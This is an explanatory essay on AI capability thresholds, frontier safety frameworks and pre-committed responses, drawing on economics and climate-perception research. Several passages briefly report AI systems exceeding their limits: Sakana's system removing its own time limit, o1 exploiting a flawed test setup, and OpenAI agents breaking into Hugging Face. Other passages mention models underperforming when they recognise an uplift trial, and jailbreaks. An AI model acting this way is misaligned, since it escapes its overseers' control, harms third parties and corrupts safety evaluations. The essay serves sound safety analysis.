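# Setting AI capability thresholds and committing to responses in advance

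## What capability thresholds and pre-committed responses are

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model that triggers a response. A pre-committed response is what a developer or a government promises in advance to do if a model reaches that level, such as strengthening safeguards, restricting access or pausing training. Together they form an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then Y must be in place. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI models have used these commitments to manage severe risks, chiefly the risk that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or speed up AI research beyond people's ability to oversee it. A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests and responses.

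### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. Developers rely heavily on training their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can undo that training, as Holden Karnofsky points out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. This is true whether they stole the weights or downloaded them after the developer published them.

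A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. It may be a set of questions about virology, a simulated company network for the model to break into, or a study in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Testers often use a version without refusal training, because a model trained to refuse a task may still be able to do it.

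For misuse, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 20 in 100 can when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a fourfold rise in the success rate, and the choice of figure affects how alarming the result sounds. If instead 60 in 100 succeed with the textbooks and 62 with the model, the uplift is small, however good the model's answers look.

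Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation produces a falsely reassuring score. In the public log of changes to its own policy, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which the model produces many answers and the testers keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. Scores can also overstate what a model can do. If its training data included the test questions or close variants, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

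Safeguards are measures against the misuse or theft of a model. The plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 give an idea of what they involve. Against misuse, it planned four layers:

- access controls, with vetting for partners who need looser settings;
- classifiers, which are machine-learning models that scan prompts and answers in real time and can step in;
- slower and more thorough monitoring of the model's answers afterwards;
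- a procedure for finding and quickly patching new jailbreaks, the patterns of prompting that get a model to break its rules.

Anthropic listed seventeen kinds of control against theft of model weights. For example, it planned to end standing access to the weights and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Safeguards cost money and use computing power, which is one reason developers do not apply the strictest ones to every model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. This monitoring is a safeguard only in a somewhat loose sense, because it checks for unauthorised actions by the model during training and testing, when no outside user is involved.

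### One commitment, part by part

In Karnofsky's general form, a developer promises to have certain risk mitigations in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to put them there. The promise to delay is important because, without it, a developer whose safeguards were late could release the model anyway and describe the safeguards as work in progress.

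Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. In the biological case, the capability is acting as an expert adviser. Many people who might want to make a biological weapon have nobody to tell them, at each stage, what went wrong and what to try next, and a sufficiently capable model could do so. Karnofsky therefore sets the threshold at the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He wrote this as a teaching example, without the commercial and legal considerations that shape what a company writes, and words like "substantial" would need much more precise definitions before anyone could apply them.

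Nobody could responsibly run the test that would settle whether a model has this ability. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant training, give them moderate amounts of time and money, basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. The model would be over the threshold if the people who had it both succeeded reasonably often and did better than the control group. A model that raised the chance of success from one in a million to three in a million would give real uplift but still fall far short of the threshold.

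Actual tests are substitutes for this experiment. Researchers can set people laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production but use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A human expert can also play the part of a future model and answer participants' questions over chat. This does not directly measure any existing model, but it shows which steps people get stuck on and where advice helps most, and the transcripts can be used to build automated tests. Asking the model questions about biology is far cheaper than either method. When Karnofsky wrote, most testing was of this kind, and the questions were strictly easier than the task of real concern. A poor score was therefore more informative than a good one, because a model that cannot answer the questions would probably make a bad weapons adviser, but answering them all does not show that a model would make a good one.

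Because of this gap, a developer can set a trigger level below the threshold rather than wait for proof that the model has crossed it. The trigger level is the test result at which the response starts. For instance, a developer might act once a model matches specialists on written questions about failed virology experiments, before anyone has shown that the model can guide a novice in the lab. The distance between the trigger level and the threshold is the safety margin, which gives the developer time to act. Developers have tried to quantify this margin. Anthropic's first policy, for example, included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale.

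The response in the example sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, which also rules out publishing them. To check the first condition, the developer can have a red team try to extract the dangerous advice by any means it can find, and count the safeguards as sufficient only if the team fails. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, this means pausing development when the warning signs appear, because a trained model has to be stored somewhere.

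The example would work for a company or a regulator, but under the existing frameworks the company mostly judges for itself whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In April 2026, Anthropic widened the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The trust can now request outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review, criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism largely applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks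 too, because the people who weigh the evidence mostly work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies.

### Limits on compute and limits on risk

A training-compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model, regardless of what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Compute is much easier to measure than capability, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance, states that the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute thresholds in law.

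A risk threshold limits the expected harm itself. For example, a developer might declare that it will accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of its model contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. That chance depends on the model's capabilities, the strength of the safeguards and the number of people who would attempt an attack, so two models with the same capabilities can carry very different risks. Developers use capability thresholds partly because these risks are hard to estimate with any confidence. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the process Google DeepMind (2025) describes, which starts from capability levels and includes an explicit determination of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

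### Where the idea came from

In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center), proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies. Each developer would state what level of ability its current protections could handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September. It built the policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each higher level requires stricter protections.

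OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which acknowledged the idea of responsible scaling policies but graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only models that scored high or below. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first version of its own framework in May 2024. It listed thresholds and possible mitigations but did not say which mitigation went with which threshold, so on a strict reading it left many of the responses undecided.

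Karnofsky helped develop these ideas in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt them. His 2024 paper used the term "if-then commitments" for what the policies had in common and explained them to readers who had not followed the discussion. By then, sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

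### The three main frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the oldest frameworks. In the table, misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and self-improvement means using AI to speed up AI research.

| Developer and framework | Name of its levels | Domains covered | Latest version found, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds (earlier versions tied them to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings | 3.3, in effect since 26 May 2026 |
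| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | 2, dated 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels; since April 2026 also Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment, now merged | 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 |

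OpenAI has revised its document once, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised theirs several times, so any claim that a developer kept or broke a commitment has to specify the version. Anthropic's log lists eight versions in under three years, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 that changed what the company promises to do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version.

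OpenAI's position is less clear. Version 2 of its framework dropped the two lower grades. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. It cited a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The press, including Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. Her description of the framework as mostly dating from December 2023 overlooks the April 2025 revision.

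No Version 3 had appeared by December. When OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still referred readers to the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI set out early guidelines for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run) and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. Version 2 is therefore still the framework to hold OpenAI to for 2026, although the company says some of its current practices go further.

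## How gradual growth can pass without a response

New AI models usually improve on their predecessors by modest amounts, while strong safeguards and pauses can be expensive. At each release, a developer can therefore argue in good faith that the latest results do not justify the expense. If that argument succeeds every time, models can go from harmless to dangerous without anyone having decided to accept the danger.

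### Why passing a test rarely settles anything

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. AI models already score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants, which alarms some people. Skeptics reply that the questions only require facts anyone could look up. The executive asks experts for questions that a search engine cannot answer, and models do about as well as PhD students. The skeptics then object that laboratory work takes more than knowledge, because written procedures often fail at first and someone has to adapt them.

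The experts therefore write another test, in which the model must work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. When Righetti wrote in August 2024, models were much worse at this than researchers, so the executive could justify releasing the model. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview came close to human experts at correcting laboratory instructions, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

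Even a model that passes might not help a beginner much, since a beginner may not know what to ask or how to handle a pipette. A hands-on study with beginners would address that objection. But if the model helped them, critics could still say that the virus in the study was an easy one, or that a terrorist would have to work in a garage without professional equipment. They could also point out that an attacker has to obtain materials and plan the attack.

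Most of these objections are reasonable, but critics raise them after seeing the result, and nobody has said which result would be enough. Righetti would instead work backwards from a trial so realistic that a pass would justify costly action.

Like Karnofsky, he finds a failed test more informative than a passed one. Suppose, for illustration, that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model could make a beginner dangerous. Suppose also that 95% of models that could do this would pass a written biology test, along with half of the harmless ones. A fail lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%, whereas a pass raises it only to about 17%. Now suppose that models' general knowledge of biology improves until 90% of the harmless ones pass too. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to about 10.5%.

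Researchers call a test saturated when so many models score close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes well between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists saturation among the weaknesses of the tests that companies and governments use, in part, to make release decisions. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication Transformer that models were saturating new tests faster and faster. For instance, models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, within a year of its release in 2023.

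The cycle was still under way in July 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) looked for biological tests that models had not saturated, that the research community had validated, and that were clearly connected to real risk. It found no single test that could serve as the main indicator, although scores on some tests of tacit knowledge and biological design were still rising. It also warned that a model may underperform when it recognises that it is in an uplift trial, so a lower score might not be reassuring.

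Anthropic described much the same situation in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the test results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

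Developers did respond to some of these results, however. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, reports protective measures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well. But these developers already had frameworks with thresholds, and Anthropic found the burden of its safeguards reasonable. In a second paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky sees no clear need for an if-then commitment where the mitigations are easy. Responding is harder when it would seriously hurt the developer, and Anthropic doubts that it could carry out some of the strictest safeguards alone. It also says that its uncertainty weakened its case for action by the rest of the industry.

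### Fixed and moving reference points

A similar problem arises when a developer compares each model only with the one before. For example, a hypothetical company might forbid any release from raising a numerical measure of risk by more than 10% over the previous release. If every release raises the measure by the full 10%, then after *n* releases it is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value.

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start | Within a fixed limit of 1.5 times the start? |
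|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.21 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 | No |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.59 | No |

The company never breaks its rule, yet after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its starting value. A fixed limit of 1.5 times the starting value would have stopped the company at the fifth release. With smaller increases of 5% per release, the company would still exceed that limit, but not until the ninth.

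Measurement error makes comparing each new model with the previous one even less reliable. If a test is accurate only to within about 10%, the company may not be able to tell whether a new model is riskier than the last, but it would almost certainly notice a rise of 160% over ten releases.

A limit with a fixed reference point can still be badly chosen. If the starting risk is tiny, one and a half times that risk is tiny too. In Karnofsky's example from the previous section, a model raises the chance of making a weapon from one in a million to three in a million. The risk triples, which is well over a limit of 1.5 times, but it is still far below his threshold. The reference point has to stay fixed, but the limit also needs to correspond to a level of risk that someone has reason to care about.

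### How people respond to slow change

There is some evidence that people get used to gradual change, roughly like the frog in the story that fails to notice its water slowly heating and boils. The story is false of real frogs, and the evidence about people concerns the climate.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted each county's weekly posts about weather and related the number to how far the temperature was from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users. People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in cold seasons or unusually hot in hot ones. But after more than five consecutive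 years of unusual cold in a county, people no longer remarked on it. Interest in hot, humid weather seemed to fade even faster, although the estimates were less precise.

To check whether people had adapted, the researchers then used software to score how positive or negative the language was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made the language more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so they apparently kept making people feel worse long after people had stopped commenting on the weather.

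From these patterns, Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against a weighted average of the weather two to eight years earlier. This is a moving reference point, much like the 10% rule above. If temperatures rise by a constant amount each year, the gap between the present and that average stays the same. For example, with warming of 0.05°C a year and an average lag of four years, people would feel 0.2°C above normal whether the total warming was 1°C or 4°C. When the researchers applied their estimated baseline to a high-emissions projection for the United States, an average of 26% of years this century were cooler than "normal".

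In a second set of experiments, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the form of the information matters. For *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), they recruited 799 people online and showed each of them one graph about a fictional town. The graph showed either the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019 or only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The graphs were matched in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both forms. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the yes-or-no graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for the temperature graph. The effect was fairly modest (a standardised difference of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54). With real data from five lakes and another 247 people, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7 respectively.

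A further experiment showed 398 people either yes-or-no data or temperatures, both generated with a constant rate of change. Of those who saw yes-or-no data, 73% thought there had been a marked break in the pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. A statistical model for finding sudden shifts was also more likely to find one in the yes-or-no data. With temperatures, it could treat a gradual rise as ordinary variation from year to year.

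Neither study involves AI, and their numbers are unlikely to apply to it. Moore and colleagues measured what ordinary people remarked on, whereas a developer can look up old test scores. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may not get used to acute events such as storms and floods so easily. Participants in Liu's experiments saw eighty years of data in about two minutes and rated what they perceived, without having to act or pay for anything. The findings probably apply best to the public and to politicians, who mostly hear about the latest model and have little reason to compare it with one from several years ago.

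Liu and colleagues advise communicators to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. Their results are a reason for some caution, because the yes-or-no graphs worked partly by making people see a jump that was not there. People choose where to set a capability threshold, unlike the point at which a lake freezes, and the threshold could likewise lead them to treat a model just over it as quite different from one just under it.

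### Milestones that have already passed

Several writers argue that AI has already passed important milestones in this way. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander lists abilities that people once considered proof of real intelligence, such as winning at chess or working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Each time computers acquired one of these abilities, people decided it had been a poor test. He thinks the same is happening with signs of danger.

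In 2010, an AI that removed its own restrictions or hacked its way out of a test would have alarmed people. By 2024, models had done both in a limited sense. A paper-writing system from the Japanese company Sakana edited its own code to remove a time limit, but it was a coding tool fixing a timeout error. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise and accidentally made the target file unreachable. The model got the file anyway through a badly configured part of the testing system, but OpenAI had told it to hack. Alexander largely accepts these mundane explanations, and this bothers him because he thinks "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it."

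OpenAI cited its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face when it announced changes to its framework. But this response came after the agents had broken into another company's systems, which is too late to count as heeding a warning.

As a remedy, Michael Dickens suggests in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* that developers act as if they had written their commitments a few years ago, and do whatever they would have promised then. His hypothetical commitment from 2020 calls for a pause if an AI appears deceptive, escapes containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent by carrying out tasks with some independence. He argues that models have now done or nearly done all of this, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on mitigations and the companies have implemented them. He does not think the borderline cases matter much, because a developer should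 stop when a model looks potentially dangerous rather than wait for certainty.

This helps people notice that standards have drifted, but it would make a poor rule. Dickens wrote the 2020 list after learning what models would do, and someone else could write a much more lenient one. His condition about agents would now cover ordinary coding assistants. It also leaves out what people have learned since 2020 about which abilities are dangerous. Documents that developers wrote at the time are better evidence of what they would have promised, and such documents have existed since September 2023.

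David Manheim claims in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* (2026) that AI has already crossed most of the plausible red lines, meaning limits that developers should never cross. In his account, a capability arrives, companies deploy it, and people then argue about definitions. His best example is AI acting independently on the internet. Earlier proposals sought to forbid this, but companies now sell it as a feature and discuss permissions and monitoring. His evidence on self-replicating AI is weaker. He cites Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. Those tests therefore could not rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, but they did not show that the model had reached it.

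One reader replied to Manheim that doing very well on benchmarks is very different from posing a serious danger. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier discussion of red lines Manheim had cited, objected that past failures do not make red lines useless, any more than a murder makes criminal law unnecessary. Manheim answered that he supports red lines backed by enforcement, but that each line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less effective.

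Sometimes people are right to drop a milestone because it proved a poor sign of danger. Alexander concedes this about chess and about ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that fooled some people into thinking it was human. Passing a milestone matters more when people were relying on AI's inability to pass it as a reason to think AI was safe. Nobody had relied on computers being bad at chess for this, so the world champion's loss in 1997 had little bearing on safety. Developers did rely on models being bad at biology. Critics may be right that a model that passes a biology test could still be useless to a terrorist, but its developer has lost one reason for believing it safe and needs to find another. Chan told Transformer that the argument for safety then has to rest on countermeasures, such as refusal training or a second model that monitors the first, and that developers were "not at all" ready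 to make that argument.

The o1 incident shows why dropping a milestone entirely can be a mistake. The incident was weak evidence that the model was trying to escape, since OpenAI had asked it to hack, but much better evidence that models could find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them.

### Steady skill and sudden usefulness

The discussion so far is based on the assumption that danger grows about as smoothly as test scores. An opposing view is that a model's underlying skill may rise steadily while its usefulness for a particular task jumps. This can happen when a task has many steps and a single mistake causes the whole task to fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and success on each is independent of the others. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and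 82% at 99%.

Coding assistants are a recent example of gradual growth. In early 2025, their mistakes often led to more mistakes, and experienced programmers gained little from using them. By the end of the year, some companies were using them for much of their software development, although no single model was radically different from the one before it.

The same pattern appears more slowly in chess. Since the 1980s, engines have improved by roughly 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At that rate, an engine rated 250 points below a grandmaster would be 250 points above that player ten years later, and under the standard formula its expected score against them would rise from about 19% to 81%. Most of the improvement before and after that decade would barely show in the results. Even so, ten years is plenty of time to notice, so an S-shaped curve does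 not by itself mean that danger will arrive without warning. Whether there is warning depends on how much the underlying skill improves between one test and the next.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model that does not show an ability in tests probably cannot use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before a model becomes dangerous, and sudden usefulness threatens this premise. In the 20-step example, someone who tests only the whole task sees almost no successes while the success rate per step climbs to 80%. Someone who tests individual steps sees the improvement early, but needs to know how the steps combine to judge when it will matter. Monitoring therefore needs both kinds of test, on a scale fine enough to show progress before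 a model can do the whole task.

In real tasks, a person can repeat a failed step, and the steps a model cannot help with, such as obtaining materials, may keep the overall chance of success low. Different dangerous abilities may also arrive at different times, which would let researchers study one before the next appears. But a developer that tests only at each release could still find 12% success at one release and 82% at the next. If strong safeguards take months to build, the developer would have to start building them while the success rate still looked low.

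## Why deciding in advance can help

When a developer has to start work on safeguards early, some of the people involved will think the danger is years away or will never come. Holden Karnofsky argues in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that these people can still agree on what to do if the danger does come, and that agreeing early has practical benefits.

### Agreement without a shared forecast

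Suppose one manager thinks there is an 80% chance that within two years their company will have a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, and another manager puts the chance at 5%. Strong safeguards would cost $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm from such a model. If the company has to decide today, the first manager would buy the safeguards, expecting them to prevent $80 million of harm, and the second would not, expecting them to prevent only $5 million. But both can agree now to buy the safeguards if such a model appears, because spending $10 million would then prevent $100 million of harm, whatever each manager had predicted.

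Karnofsky thinks this makes if-then commitments an appealing compromise. People who expect the danger soon also expect the protections to be required soon, while people who doubt it expect to pay for little more than testing. A 2024 essay in Transformer calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" for the same reason. Karnofsky hopes it could also help with the dispute over publishing model weights, by letting people discuss which abilities would make publication too dangerous rather than whether open models are good or bad.

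The compromise still requires both managers to believe that the ability would lead to harm. A manager who thinks terrorists would fail anyway for lack of materials has no reason to sign. The managers also have to agree on what would show that a model has the ability.

Suppose that two years later the managers still put the chance that the company's newest model is dangerous at 80% and 5%. The model passes a written biology test that 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass. The first manager's estimate rises to 88%, and the second's to only about 9%. Since the safeguards cost a tenth of the harm they would prevent, they are worth buying only if the chance is above 10%, so the second manager still refuses. If only 10% of harmless models would pass the test, a pass would raise the second manager's estimate to 33%, and both would want the safeguards. The promise therefore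 needs to name a test result, and people with very different forecasts will find it easier to agree on one if the test reliably separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Better tests, earlier hiring and practice for regulators

Karnofsky's second argument is that a threshold gives test designers a clear goal, which is to find out whether a model is close to it. In his example about weapons advice, he suggests setting the threshold where an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, would have a greater than 10% chance of success with the model's help. Researchers could design an expensive study around those figures and then look for cheap tests that approximate its results. This would make it harder for critics to keep raising new objections, as they did with Righetti's imaginary chief executive.

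A threshold also helps a company plan. If the company expects a model to reach the threshold in two years, and the necessary security would take eighteen months to build, it has six months to find the staff and money. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time for its ASL-3 protections. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build good safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them. That depends on companies holding back models that lack safeguards, since otherwise a competitor can avoid the expense of building them.

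Karnofsky's last argument is that voluntary commitments could inform regulation. In 2024, people had little experience writing these commitments, and he expected many of the early tests and protections to look ill-conceived after a year or two. He thought voluntary commitments were probably the fastest way to learn what worked. In his sketch of a timeline, more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, and formal standards and outside audits would follow. Governments could begin to write proven practices into regulation, perhaps after as little as two years. Karnofsky reassessed the approach in 2026, but his 2024 argument is still the clearest statement of what its supporters hoped for.

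### Plans that their makers later abandon

People can agree on a plan and still not want to carry it out when the time comes. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even to a government that knows exactly what it wants and how its policies work.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If it announced that it would never pay for flood protection there, and people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams and levees.

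The government has not changed its aims in this story, and it is not being short-sighted. The problem is that people act early on the basis of what they expect the government to do later. Let π₂ be the later policy, *x*₁ what people do beforehand, and *S* the value of the outcome to society. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes treats *x*₁ as fixed. A government that commits to the whole plan at the start also takes into account

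(d*x*₁/dπ₂) × (d*S*/d*x*₁),

where the second factor includes any effect of *x*₁ on what people do later. The first factor is how much the expected policy changes people's early behaviour, and the second is how much that behaviour matters. If either is zero, committing early makes no difference.

A similar problem could arise inside an AI company. Suppose its product division can have safeguards ready by the release date for $10 million. If they are not ready, delaying the release would cost the company $50 million, while releasing the model without them would cost it an expected $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The company would therefore release the model without them. The product division knows this in advance, so if it has to pay for the safeguards from its own budget but does not bear the cost of the lawsuits, it has no financial reason to build them.

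Now suppose the company has bound itself to delay, and the division would bear the cost. The division spends $10 million to avoid losing $50 million. The safeguards are ready on time, so the delay never happens, and the company is $10 million better off than before. Counting any harm to people outside the company would make the case stronger.

The promise in this example only works if the division believes it. If the company's leaders can rewrite the policy on the release date, the division can expect them to do so and will behave much as if there were no policy.

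The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided someone sets them out beforehand. An if-then commitment is a binding rule of this kind. Kydland and Prescott note that planners can allow for uncertainty by making each decision depend on things they will be able to observe.

But this only covers uncertainty that the planners thought of. The government in the flood example understands floods and knows what levees cost. A developer writing a policy for models that do not exist yet knows much less, and a rule based on a wrong guess about where the danger lies could lead to worse decisions than good judgement at the time. This is a reason to keep a way to revise the rule, but also to make revision slow or give outsiders a say, so that the company cannot simply drop the rule when it becomes expensive.

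### Arbitrary lines that hold

When danger grows gradually, there may be no natural place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point suggests how people can still choose one. A focal point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but cannot contact each other might both go to the main railway station at noon because both are likely to think of it, even if it isn't the best place to meet.

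In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander applies this to a person whose values change along the way. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill lowers his reluctance to murder by one percentage point. Gandhi thinks he would still be a committed pacifist with 95% of his reluctance left, so he plans to take five pills and give the $5 million to charity.

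But by the time Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, he cares slightly less about pacifism, so he is comfortable with dropping another five points, to 90%. If he keeps reasoning this way, he takes all 100 pills and ends up with $100 million and no reluctance to murder, an outcome the original Gandhi would have rejected at once.

Alexander's solution is for the original Gandhi to commit to stopping at five pills. For instance, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The choice of five is arbitrary, but it matters that Gandhi sets the limit while he still has his original values and that he will lose something if he breaks it.

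Alexander gives a more ordinary example: he is playing a computer game and wants to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and at 12:10 another ten seem just as harmless. He can stop more easily if he sees the choice as between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night. Midnight is also easier to defend than 12:10 because it is a round number he would have thought of anyway.

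An AI company's values could change in a similar way. With each release, more of its revenue may depend on powerful models, and some of the staff who objected may leave. This differs from getting used to gradual change, because the company might remember what it considered dangerous three years ago but care less about it now. A threshold it agreed on earlier, ideally with outsiders who would object if the company moved it, gives it a place to stop even if nobody can show that a model just above the threshold is much more dangerous than one just below.

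People can sometimes move such a line and still hold the new one. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other unpopular opinions, so the exception seems to have become an accepted line of its own. Likewise, a developer can revise a threshold without giving up on thresholds, but the new one should be as clear as the old one and have the support of people besides the developer.

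### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Schelling's argument suggests that people should cooperate more easily around a clear line than a blurred one. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a related prediction with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They had climate change in mind but did not mention it to the students.

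The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to twenty chips for a shared project, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a danger threshold, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

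In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In a second version, students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In a third, they knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be from 100 to 200 chips with equal probability. The fourth version combined both kinds of uncertainty. A computerised spinning wheel settled the unknown values after the students had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

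| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10–20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 chips | €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 chips | €10–20 | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When students did not know the threshold, they proposed higher targets but contributed only about half as much. In both versions with a known threshold, 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one person who gave far less than promised. In the versions with an unknown threshold, 82% and 75% contributed less than they had pledged. Only four of those twenty groups gave enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and none of the four had more than a 20% chance.

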